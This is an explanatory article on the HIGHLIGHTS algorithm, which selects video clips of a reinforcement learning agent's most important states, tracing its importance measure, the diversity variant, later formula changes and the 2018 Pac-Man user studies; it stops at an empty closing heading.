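# The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm for summarizing the behavior of reinforcement learning agents

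## Before 2018: why agents need summaries, and where the importance measure came from

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that produces short video summaries of how an artificial agent behaves. Dan Amir, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Ofra Amir, then at the Technion in Haifa, introduced it in *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) at AAMAS, a yearly conference on autonomous agents. The algorithm runs a trained agent in simulation and keeps a few clips around the moments when, by the agent's own estimates, the choice of action matters most. Someone who has to decide whether to rely on the agent can watch those clips instead of hours of recordings. The agent's estimates come from its training.

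### Reinforcement learning in Pac-Man

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, using numerical rewards as its only feedback. Most of the research behind HIGHLIGHTS used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player steers through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) trained agents on a version where an ordinary pellet earns 10 points and a power pellet earns 50. A power pellet also makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. The ghosts chase Pac-Man 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. A game ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man, or after 2,000 steps.

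A state is the whole situation at one step. In Pac-Man, it consists of the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining pellets, each ghost's previous move, and whether each ghost is edible. An action is a move up, down, left or right, though walls usually rule some of these out. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, here the points it earns. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that combines a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the reward for each action in each state, and a function that gives the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

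The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. Following the policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of consecutive states and the action taken in each.

Many agents derive their policy from Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values need only pick the action with the highest one. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, a standard way of acquiring them:

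$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

After each move, the agent shifts its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward $r$ it has just received and the best Q-value available in the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

A table with one entry for every state and action would be too large for Pac-Man. The maze has 1,293 locations, and each ghost and pellet multiplies the number of states. Torrey and Taylor's agents therefore computed each Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet after a given move, and learned the weights. Their better design, with seven features, reached about 3,800 points out of a possible 5,600, while an agent moving at random averaged 250 points a game. Its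 Q-values were good enough for competent play, but they were still estimates, and such estimates are worse earlier in training.

### What a person needs to know about an agent

Seven weights describe such a Pac-Man player exactly, but most people would learn almost nothing from them about how it plays. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) cites research finding that people struggle to infer a system's behavior from its design, and that their mental models of the systems they use are incomplete and unstable. Yet users still have to make decisions about agents, and Amir and Amir had in mind choosing between alternative agents and deciding when an agent can work alone. For example, a driver who can anticipate where a self-driving car will perform badly is better prepared to take over.

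People can learn how an agent behaves by watching it, but much of what it does is dull (Amir and Amir's example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and a viewer who gives up early or stops paying attention may miss the part that mattered. Sports scouting agencies solve the same problem for human players with highlight videos. Amir and Amir borrow this idea, but scouting videos tend to show only successes, and they argue that a summary of an agent should show what it does in the situations of interest, whether it succeeds or fails.

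A bad selection of examples can mislead people as well as bore them. *From Actions to Words* (2025) notes in its review of later experiments that people's interpretation of a policy depends heavily on which examples they see.

In 2018 most methods for explaining agents gave local explanations, which account for a particular decision, rather than global explanations, which convey the policy as a whole. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) use this distinction in *ASQ-IT*, and it is now common in the field. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne illustrate it with a medical agent. A local explanation gives the reasons why the agent prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient, while a global summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each. A local explanation also usually comes after the decision, but someone choosing an agent needs to know beforehand what it is likely to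 do.

Some earlier tools covered more than single decisions. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah built a system that lets people ask a robot about its behavior in different states, but the user has to think of the questions. Karen Myers summarized plans made of tasks and subtasks. This format suits short plans towards a fixed goal but cannot describe a policy over a vast number of states.

Another way to give a global explanation is to make the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree or a set of rules. Saulières lists 88 works that attempt this and treats policy summaries as a separate family. A decision tree specifies an action for every state, but a person must still work out how the agent will behave when it follows those branches. Clips show that behavior directly, though they cover only a small fraction of the states.

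Amir and Amir turned the task into a formal problem. Given execution traces, which are recordings of the agent's states and actions, choose a set of trajectories

$$T = \langle t_1, \dots, t_k \rangle$$

where each trajectory consists of $l$ consecutive states and the actions taken in them:

$$\langle (s_i,a_i), \dots, (s_{i+l-1},a_{i+l-1}) \rangle$$

The result is a policy summary, which Amir and Amir call a "strategy summary". The summary budget $k$ limits the time and mental effort a viewer needs. The units are trajectories because a single state and its action often mean little out of context; a viewer learns very little from one second of a self-driving car's behavior. Amir and Amir also mention an alternative that they left for later, which is to fix what the summary must achieve, such as a certain coverage of the possible states, and look for the smallest summary that achieves it.

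This statement leaves open which trajectories to choose. Amir and Amir name several considerations, including how varied the chosen states are and how often the agent encounters them. They build their basic algorithm on another consideration, which is how much depends on the agent's choice of action in a state. For example, which turn a driver takes in a city hardly matters if the next one leads to a similar arrival time. Whether to leave the highway at an exit matters more, because missing it can cause a long delay. They call this property the importance of a state and measure it as the difference between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values in that state.

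Amir and Amir want viewers to see the agent in states that the viewers themselves would consider important, such as those where a mistake would have serious consequences. The measure picks out states where the agent's estimates of its actions' results differ greatly. The assumption that these are the same states needs evidence. They may largely coincide for a well-trained agent, but Amir and Amir concede that a poor agent's estimates may miss situations that a person would worry about.

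### State importance in research on teaching agents

The importance measure is more than twenty years older than HIGHLIGHTS, and it originally had nearly the opposite meaning. Clouse's 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that learns with help from a more experienced one. The student asked for advice whenever its confidence in a state was low, and Clouse estimated that confidence from the spread of the student's own Q-values. A small spread meant that all actions looked about equally good to the student, so it presumably did not know what to do.

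Torrey and Taylor moved the decision to the teacher. In their framework, a trained agent watches a student play and can tell it the right action up to a fixed number of times. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice to a student that trained over hundreds of games, where a single well-played game lasted about 2,000 steps. Torrey and Taylor hoped that such teachers would eventually instruct people, who, unlike agents, have limited patience and attention.

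How should a teacher spend its allowance? Games, Torrey and Taylor observe, "often have calmer and tenser moments", and advice should do more good in the tense ones. To find them they took Clouse's formula and fed it the teacher's fully learned Q-values in place of the student's half-learned ones. A large spread now meant that the choice had real consequences. They compared four rules:

- Early advising spends the advice on the first states the student meets.
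- Importance advising saves it for states whose importance passes a threshold.
- Mistake correcting adds a further condition, that the student has announced a wrong move.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess at what the student will do.

When teacher and student shared the same learning method and features, importance advising was "slightly but consistently better" than early advising. For students with the seven-feature design, importance advising was significantly better than no advice, but early advising was not. The advantage over early advising disappeared in some pairings where the teacher and student differed, for example when a teacher with the weaker set of features advised a student with the stronger one. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which somewhat favors the rules that have a threshold to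 tune. Mistake correcting, which also uses the student's intended action, did better than importance advising throughout the Pac-Man experiments.

Ofra Amir came to the measure through this line of work. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), which she wrote with Kamar and colleagues while at Harvard, addresses a problem that Torrey and Taylor had left out. Their teacher has to watch the student constantly until the advice runs out, which a human teacher would find tiring and might not do.

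Their Pac-Man experiments give the clearest support for using importance to pick moments. After 200 training games with a teacher that corrected mistakes only in important states, students averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 under the next best rule. This teacher also did better than one that corrected every mistake until the allowance ran out, so correcting mistakes does not by itself explain the gain. However, the teacher had to look at about 72,000 states, compared with fewer than 6,400 under any rule that left the student to ask for help.

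Amir, Kamar and colleagues then had the student and teacher share the decision about when to give advice. The student called for the teacher's attention when the spread of its own Q-values was large, and the teacher decided whether the state deserved advice. Students learned about as well as before, and the teacher looked at roughly 11% fewer states, although the teaching stretched over more games. When the student instead followed Clouse's rule and called for attention when the spread was small, the results were worse than when it called at random. A small spread may mean that the student is unsure, or equally that no available move would do much harm.

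Two details of that study matter for HIGHLIGHTS. The student's noisy Q-values led it to raise many false alarms, and the scheme worked because a competent teacher screened them out. The paper also warned that the measure would probably fail where irreversible mistakes are rare. For example, a robot mapping new territory can undo each step immediately, so few of its states would stand out.

HIGHLIGHTS replaces the student with a human viewer and keeps the importance formula. The limit on advice becomes a limit on the number of clips, and each clip includes the states around the important moment because a person needs context that a learning program does not. The Q-values now come from the agent being examined instead of a proven expert. That agent may be a bad one, and there is no teacher to discard the states it wrongly marks as important. A clip also shows what the agent does, right or wrong,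 whereas a teacher passes on the action it rates best. The strongest signal in Torrey and Taylor's experiments was advance knowledge of the learner's mistakes. HIGHLIGHTS has no equivalent because it doesn't model what a viewer already believes about the agent, so it may use a clip on behavior that everyone would have expected.

### The strategy summarization framework

At the same conference, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) presented the larger research program to which HIGHLIGHTS belongs, in *Agent Strategy Summarization*. They thought "explainable AI" was too broad a goal to measure progress against, and proposed summarizing strategies as a more specific one. Their longer 2019 article describes HIGHLIGHTS as preliminary work within this program. The framework has three parts, which the article illustrates with robots that search for victims after an earthquake.

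State extraction is the choice of which states to show. Selecting by importance would pick out moments when a wrong move could bring down a building, but a summary made only of these might show one near-collapse after another and never a fire or a room with poor visibility. The authors therefore also want summaries to cover different kinds of states, take into account how likely each is, and, for a user choosing between two robots, include states where the robots would act differently. The 2019 article adds another approach, which selects the examples from which a learning algorithm could best reconstruct the policy. This approach relies on people generalizing from examples as the algorithm does, and in the authors' own early work, the reconstruction was often poor when one model selected the examples and a different one learned from them. The authors also suggest having people program agents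 with the strategies they would use themselves. The distinctions in their code would indicate which situations people find worth telling apart, without relying on the judgment of the agent under study.

World-state representation concerns how to present a state in terms a person understands. A rescue robot works from raw sensor readings, while its operator thinks in terms of a map and the likelihood of collapse in each area. Translating between the two requires either questioning experts or grouping states in which many different strategies choose the same action. Pac-Man mostly avoids this problem because its screen already shows the state in a form people can read. The game is therefore an easy place to start, but a poor guide to how well summaries would work for an agent that trades stocks.

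The third part is the interface. Video suits robots and cars, but a financial agent may need text or charts. The authors also wanted users to be able to direct the summary, for example by asking for the riskiest situations or for what a robot would do in a scenario they describe. HIGHLIGHTS offers none of this, since the viewer receives a finished set of clips. Amitai, Amir and Avni later built ASQ-IT, which retrieves clips that match a user's query. The user specifies through drop-down menus how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. Their version for a simulated highway allows 30,000 different queries.

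The 2019 article also proposes ways to test whether a summary works. Researchers can measure whether it helps people predict the agent's next action, understand its goals, cooperate with it, or pick the best of several agents. They can also measure whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, and how much mental effort the summary takes. The article predicts that different summaries will suit different purposes. An operator looking for a robot's blind spots might want to see important states, while a buyer comparing two robots might want to see situations where they would act differently.

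## The 2018 algorithm and its diversity variant

At every step of a simulated game, HIGHLIGHTS computes the importance of the state the agent has reached, with the formula that Torrey and Taylor had used to time advice. For an agent with policy $\pi$, Amir and Amir define it as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

If Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and the agent's Q-values for the four moves are 50, 49, 48 and 47, the state's importance is 50 − 47 = 3, because the worst move is almost as good as the best. Beside a ghost, Q-values of 120, 40, 35 and 30 give an importance of 120 − 30 = 90. Importance depends only on the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, so a state where all four moves are worth about 1,000 points can score as low as the corridor. A state where ghosts have already trapped Pac-Man also scores low, since every move ends the same way. The earlier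 state where a different turn would still have saved Pac-Man scores high.

### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The procedure has five settings, to which Amir and Amir gave these values for Pac-Man:

| Setting | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | Summary budget, the number of clips | 5 |
| $l$ | Length of each clip, in states | 40 |
| numSimulations | Games the agent plays | 50 |
| intervalSize | Pause after each selection, in states | 50 |
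| statesAfter | States in the clip that follow the important one | 10 |

The program keeps a rolling window of the most recent states and actions, never longer than one clip. It stores the summary in a priority queue, a list from which it can always remove the least important entry first. A counter, which starts at zero, enforces the pause. At each step of each game, the program does the following:

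1. It lets the agent act and adds the state and action to the window. If the window already holds 40 pairs, it drops the oldest.
2. If the counter is above zero, it lowers it by one.
3. It computes the importance of the state.
4. If exactly 10 steps have passed since the last selection, it saves the contents of the window as the clip for that selection.
5. If the counter is at zero, it considers the state for the summary. The state enters if the summary has fewer than five entries or if its importance exceeds the lowest one there, in which case it replaces that entry. The program then sets the counter to 50.

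When the program selects an important state, it records only the importance score. It saves the clip ten steps later, once the agent has reached the ten states that should follow. The window then holds the 29 states before the important one, the state itself and the ten after it.

The five clips and the window together hold at most 240 state-action pairs, however long the agent plays. Amir and Amir chose this online design, which decides on each state as it arrives, to save memory and running time. They also note that it could run during the agent's training with no added overhead. In their experiments they ran it after training, so every clip shows the final policy.

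The pause prevents clips from overlapping. After selecting a state, the program ignores the next 49 states, and each clip begins 29 states before its selected state, so at least ten states separate two clips from the same game. As a result, states 11 to 20 steps after a selected state can never appear in the summary, however important they are.

The effect appears in a small example with a budget of two clips. Each clip has three states, which are the important state and the ones immediately before and after it. The pause is four, so the program ignores three states after each selection.

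| Step | Importance | What the program does | Importance scores in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Adds the state, since there is room | 20 |
| 2–4 | 5, 8, 6 | Pauses | 20 |
| 5 | 60 | Adds the state, since there is room | 20, 60 |
| 6 | 15 | Pauses | 20, 60 |
| 7 | 90 | Pauses | 20, 60 |
| 8 | 10 | Pauses | 20, 60 |
| 9 | 40 | Replaces the entry with 20 | 60, 40 |
| 10 | 12 | Pauses | 60, 40 |

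The two most important states scored 90 and 60, but the summary contains the states that scored 60 and 40. The clips cover steps 4 to 6 and 8 to 10, so the viewer never sees step 7. A HIGHLIGHTS summary therefore may not include the $k$ most important states. Over 50 games of Pac-Man the loss is probably small, because a similar situation will likely recur outside a pause.

The published pseudocode also does not empty the window or reset the counter when a new game starts. If Pac-Man died five steps after an important state, the clip would continue into the start of the next game, unless the actual program handles that case separately.

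### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

When an agent's most important states resemble each other, the basic algorithm fills the summary with nearly identical clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the importance of each new state with that of the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state's clip with the new one only if the new state is more important.

This requires a distance between states. Amir and Amir assume that one is available and suggest the Euclidean distance between feature vectors:

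$$d(s,s') = \sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(f_i(s) - f_i(s')\bigr)^2}$$

In their 2019 article, Amir and colleagues add that users or experts in the domain could tune the measure of similarity.

In a second toy run, each state has two features, the distance to the nearest ghost and the distance to the nearest power pellet. The summary has room for two clips and already contains A and B. Then C, D and E arrive in that order, far enough apart that the pause has no effect.

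| State | Distance to ghost | Distance to power pellet | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 85 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 70 |
| E | 1 | 8 | 95 |

Under the basic rule, C replaces B, D fails to enter, and E replaces C. The final summary contains A and E, two almost identical encounters with a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares C with A, which is 1 unit away, and rejects C because its importance is 85 and A's is 90. It also compares D with A and rejects D, then replaces A with E. The final summary contains E and B. B has the lowest importance of the five states, but it stays because no similar state arrived, so the viewer sees how the agent approaches a power pellet.

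A drawback of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is that it always matches a new state with its nearest neighbor, even if that neighbor is not very near. It therefore discards D, although D is more important than B and, at a distance of 3.6 units, fairly different from A.

### Too many actions, and the second-best gap

Amir and Amir concede that their importance measure is sensitive to the number of actions. When there are many, the lowest Q-value may belong to an action the agent would never consider. For example, if the corridor state had a fifth action with an estimated value of −200, its importance would jump from 3 to 250, far above the 90 of the state beside the ghost, even though the agent would never take that action.

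They proposed to try the variance of the Q-values instead, or measures based on regret. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, worked out the variance version:

$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a}\bigl[Q^\pi(s,a)\bigr]$$

with every action weighted equally. They derive it as the amount by which fixing the action reduces the uncertainty about the total reward. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, it picked out moments when the paddle had to move towards the ball, but not a later frame in which the paddle was already certain to hit it. The method also copes with continuous actions, such as the forces that drive a simulated walking robot, by sampling 1,000 actions at random. Karino and colleagues used it mainly to speed up learning and did not test whether it helps people understand an agent.

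However, variance does not solve the problem of the neglected action. In the four-action examples, the variance is 1.25 in the corridor and about 1,367 beside the ghost. Adding the fifth action raises the corridor's variance to about 9,881, so the unimportant state again scores higher.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran into this problem in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020; journal version 2021), when they adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. Their agents played Pac-Man on a simulated Atari 2600 and received the last four screens as raw pixels. The controller allows nine actions: doing nothing, four straight moves and four diagonal ones. They found that the original measure "did not generalize well" to this setting.

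Huber and colleagues explain that some of the nine actions overlap. In many states, "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, so an agent can settle on one and ignore the other. When they counted how often their three agents chose each action, they found that two had a clear bias against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action has little experience to correct its estimate of that action's Q-value. The lowest Q-value in a state may therefore be arbitrarily low, regardless of how dangerous the state is.

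In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues add that the game converts each diagonal move into a straight one, and that the redundant actions always had low Q-values in their agents. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) provides some independent support for the general point. It compared learned Q-values with exact ones in a problem small enough to solve completely, and most estimates were close, especially those for the actions the agent selected.

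Huber and colleagues replaced the lowest Q-value with the second highest:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

This second-best gap is 1 in the corridor, with or without the fifth action, and 80 beside the ghost. It measures how much the agent expects to lose by taking its second-best action instead of its best, while the original formula measures the expected loss from taking the worst action.

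The new formula can miss important states when two actions have the same effect. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a finding of Huber and colleagues. If "left" and "up-left" both take Pac-Man away from the ghost, and the agent has learned this correctly, its Q-values might be 120, 119, 40, 35 and 30. The original importance is still 90, but the second-best gap is 1, the same as in the corridor. The summary would therefore leave out a state in which Pac-Man's survival depends on the choice of move. The second-best gap works on Atari only to the extent that the agent undervalues one action of each interchangeable pair. Merging actions with the same effect before computing the gap could avoid this problem.

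*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) avoids the difficulty by defining a state as critical when the policy greatly prefers a small set of actions over all the others. That set could include both "left" and "up-left". The definition still requires choosing how small the set must be and how strong the preference must be.

Researchers have not settled on one formula. Septon and colleagues used the original formula for a simulated highway with five actions and the second-best gap for Atari Pac-Man. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used the second-best gap for the same highway simulator and for Frogger, where the only actions are four distinct moves. *From Actions to Words* used the original formula in 2025. Two studies that report results for HIGHLIGHTS may therefore have used different formulas to choose the clips they showed people.

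### Selecting clips from a recording

Huber and colleagues also changed the selection procedure. A neural network takes longer to compute each decision, and they wanted results that others could reproduce, so they recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play and selected states afterwards. The program sorts all recorded states by importance and goes down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in the summary or to the surrounding states in that one's clip. In the ten-step toy run above, the state that scored 90 would have come first.

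A threshold determines which states count as too similar. To set it, they drew 1,000 random states from each recording, computed the similarity of every pair, and placed the cutoff at the 3% mark of that distribution. They chose 3% by looking at samples until no obvious duplicates remained. Each summary had five clips, with 10 states before and 10 after each important one, and a minimum interval of 10 states. The Atari agent decides only once every four frames, so 21 states make a clip of roughly three seconds at 30 frames per second.

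They describe this comparison with the whole summary as equivalent to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but the two procedures can choose differently. With the five states from the second toy run and a cutoff of 2 units, the sorted procedure picks E, skips A and C as too similar, and then picks D. It leaves out B, which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV kept. The sorted procedure uses the threshold only to exclude near copies and otherwise chooses by importance. The 2018 rule keeps an unusual state until a more important state has it as a nearest neighbor.

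The cutoff depends on the purpose. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to pick 10 states to represent 1,000 when tuning another method. Of the nine cutoffs tested, from the 10th to the 40th percentile, the 30th worked best. This was ten times the value that Huber and colleagues had chosen for videos.

The summary also depends on how the distance between states is measured. Huber and colleagues measured it on the raw input, which consists of four screens of 84 by 84 pixels. Pixel distance is easy to compute but does not reflect how important a difference is. A ghost moving next to Pac-Man changes only a small patch of the screen, while a half-eaten maze differs from a full one in many places. Two clips could therefore count as different because of the pellets, even if both show the same escape from a ghost.

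### Dependence on the agent's own estimates

Neither formula helps when the agent's Q-value estimates are poor. For example, an agent that has not learned to avoid ghosts might have Q-values of 30, 29, 28 and 27 when it is next to one. The importance is 3, the same as in the corridor, so a viewer could miss the agent's most dangerous weakness.

One remedy Amir and Amir suggest is to combine the importance scores of several agents. That would need a common scale, since Amitai and Amir point out that different agents' Q-values may not be comparable. They rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

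$$Q' = \frac{Q - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

with the minimum and maximum taken over all states and actions. For a summary of one agent this makes no difference, because rescaling leaves the order of its states unchanged.

Amir and Amir also suggest scoring whole trajectories instead of single states. Amitai and Amir use a driving example to show why this could help. One agent may choose to overtake on the left and another on the right, and each may rate the other's choice as poor, yet both end up in the same place a few seconds later. Scoring only the single state would make this choice look very important.

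Even accurate Q-values can lead to uninformative clips of situations where few people would need guidance. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, in a small version of Pac-Man, the original measure gave high importance to states where Pac-Man stood directly next to food, because eating it and walking away have very different values.

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Know your Trajectory* that the original measure can be large even when several actions are good and the choice among them is not critical. They multiply it by a second factor and average the product over a trajectory. The factor that worked best was the value of the current state relative to that of the final state, a stand-in for closeness to the goal. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the five trajectories ranked highest by this score earned an average reward of 207, compared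 with 117 for those ranked highest by the original measure. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the difference was slight (−67.8 compared with −69.0).

These results do not support the objection very well. The factor that directly measured how decisive the policy was reached only 121 in LunarLander and did worse than the original in Acrobot. Clifford and colleagues also looked for the best trajectories in a mixture from all stages of training, and had no human viewers. Amir and Amir wanted a summary to include failures, so a score that favors successful runs could make a weak agent look better than it is.

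## The Pac-Man studies of 2018 and 2020

Amir and Amir tested whether clips chosen by Q-values help people judge an agent. They asked viewers which of two Pac-Man players was better, a question with a known answer. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. The 200-game and 400-game agents were the hardest pair to tell apart because their averages differed by only 470 points. The gap was 1,094 points between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, and 1,564 between the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, the easiest pair.

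### The design of the 2018 experiments

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. After a tutorial and a quiz on the rules, each participant saw nine pairs of summaries, one for each combination of three agent pairs and three summary methods. Both summaries in a pair came from the same method. Participants chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf, explained why, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They received $1.50 for taking part and 10 cents for each correct choice.

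The clips did not show the score, so participants had to judge the play itself. They could still see indirect signs of progress, and one wrote that an agent "has more of the screen cleared". Every participant judged every pair under every method, so a difference between methods cannot come from one group knowing Pac-Man better than another.

In a second task, participants saw two summaries of the same agent, made by different methods, and rated which was more helpful for assessing it. Unlike the first task, which tested whether participants chose correctly, this one measured their preferences.

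Amir and Amir report most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a group that is right 60% of the time has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. If, hypothetically, viewers of Random summaries were right 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.38 in favor of HIGHLIGHTS would give HIGHLIGHTS viewers odds of 1.5 × 2.38 = 3.57, which means they were right 78% of the time. If the Random group were right 80% of the time, the same ratio would put the HIGHLIGHTS group at about 90%. Amir and Amir call ratios from 1.5 to 3 small, from 3 to 5 medium, and above 5 large.

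| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio | Agent pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against First | 12.09 | All three |
| 1 (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against Random | 2.38 | 400 against 2,000 games |
| 2 (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS against Random | 3.06 | All three |
| 2 (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against Random | 5.15 | All three |
| 2 (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 4.2, on the hardest pair | 200 against 400 games |

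### Experiment 1: HIGHLIGHTS against First and Random

The largest effect in either experiment was the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over First, but much of it was due to First's poor results. First summaries were particularly misleading for the easiest pair, where the better agent led by more than 1,500 points. Participants often described the 2,000-game agent as risky, and one predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game before the other agent's. Amir and Amir therefore suspect that it took more risks early on.

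The First clips also left out the rewards those risks could bring. The best agent could escape ghosts, eat a power pellet and then eat the ghosts, which earns the large rewards. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of this agent showed the whole maneuver, the First summary did not, and only some Random summaries did. Someone who watches only the start of a game could therefore mistake skill for recklessness. This matters outside the experiment too, because without a summary people would naturally watch an agent from the start until they ran out of time.

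Random was harder to beat, and HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over it only when participants compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir argue that the two weaker agents were too similar for participants to tell apart easily from any summary, while the weakest and strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. If so, choosing clips carefully helps most when the difference between agents is moderate. Experiment 2 complicates this explanation, since it found an advantage over Random on all three pairs.

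The paper misprints the statistics for the comparison with Random. It reports a chi-square of 6.93 with p = 0.001, but with one degree of freedom, as is usual when comparing two methods, the p-value would be about 0.008. Elsewhere the paper correctly reports p = 0.008 for a chi-square of 6.96. The difference is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than it would be at p = 0.001.

Participants also tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful, with a median of 6 out of 7 against First and 5 against Random, where 4 means no preference. The preference was significant only for summaries of the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir offer two explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish. The weaker agents may have had few skills to show, so different sets of clips looked much alike, or their Q-values may have been less accurate, so the algorithm picked worse moments.

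### Experiment 2: the value of varied clips

Experiment 2 dropped First and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The diversity variant beat the basic algorithm only on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2 and p = 0.007. On the other two pairs, Amir and Amir found no significant difference. (When Huber and colleagues later retold this result, their text named the wrong pair as the hardest, although their chart caption has the right one.)

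Participants' explanations indicate that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries helped because a single failure or success gave viewers a concrete reason to choose an agent, whereas the basic summaries left them comparing general impressions. Many pointed out that the weaker agent's HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man, or that the stronger agent's summary showed it eating ghosts.

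But this also makes the result fragile. Different participants could see different Random summaries, but apparently everyone saw the same HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of a given agent, so the odds ratio of 4.2 depends on a handful of particular videos. If the algorithm had run on another 50 games, the summary might not have included the clip of Pac-Man's death. The significance test allows for variation among viewers but not among the summaries the algorithm could have produced.

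Participants who saw basic HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the hardest pair also did worse than those in Experiment 1. Amir and Amir reply that inattentive participants should also have done worse with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, since the same people saw both. The difference also stayed significant when they pooled the HIGHLIGHTS data from the two experiments. This makes a chance dip in one group a less likely explanation, but it does not address the small number of videos.

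Participants leaned towards HIGHLIGHTS-DIV when they rated summaries of the 400-game agent, but the preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). They had no preference between the two versions for summaries of the 2,000-game agent. In their 2019 article, Amir and colleagues wrote that attention to coverage "substantially improved" people's ability to assess agents, but this was true for only one of the three pairs of agents.

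The advantage over Random has better support. It appeared in both experiments, which had different participants, and it was significant for all three pairs when Amir and Amir pooled the data for basic HIGHLIGHTS.

### Confidence did not follow correctness

A summary could do harm by making people more confident in their judgments without improving those judgments. The 2018 results on confidence are mixed. In Experiment 1, participants were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with First on the two easier pairs, where they also chose better. When comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, they chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random but were no more confident.

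The paper's remaining comparison with Random contains an error. It reports that participants were significantly more confident with Random on the low-difficulty pair, and in the next sentence that they were significantly more confident with HIGHLIGHTS on the same pair. One of the sentences must refer to the high-difficulty pair, but it is unclear from the text which one.

In Experiment 2, participants' confidence did not always rise when their choices improved, or only then. Compared with basic HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved both confidence and choices on the hardest pair of agents, but only confidence on the easiest pair. Basic HIGHLIGHTS led to better choices than Random but did not raise confidence.

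Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it sufficient because they do not know what it left out. They conclude that people need more information about the summaries and ways to explore the agent's behavior further. They compared average confidence between methods, but do not report whether each participant's confident answers were more accurate than their hesitant ones, so their data do not establish that confident people were no more often right.

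Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, looked at this link more directly, though they did not test HIGHLIGHTS. They gave 100 people four other kinds of explanation of Atari Pac-Man agents and asked which of four goals each agent had learned to pursue, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were generally overconfident, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. When shown a written description of the agent's next action, those who felt "very confident" were right 20.8% of the time.

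The exception was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, the explanation most like a policy summary. Participants answered most accurately with it (53%), and their accuracy mostly rose with their confidence. But they gave about two-thirds of these answers with confidence or great confidence, and only about 57% of those confident answers were correct. Video may therefore give people a better sense of when they are right than some other explanations do, but still leave them overconfident.

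### Neural-network agents and saliency maps

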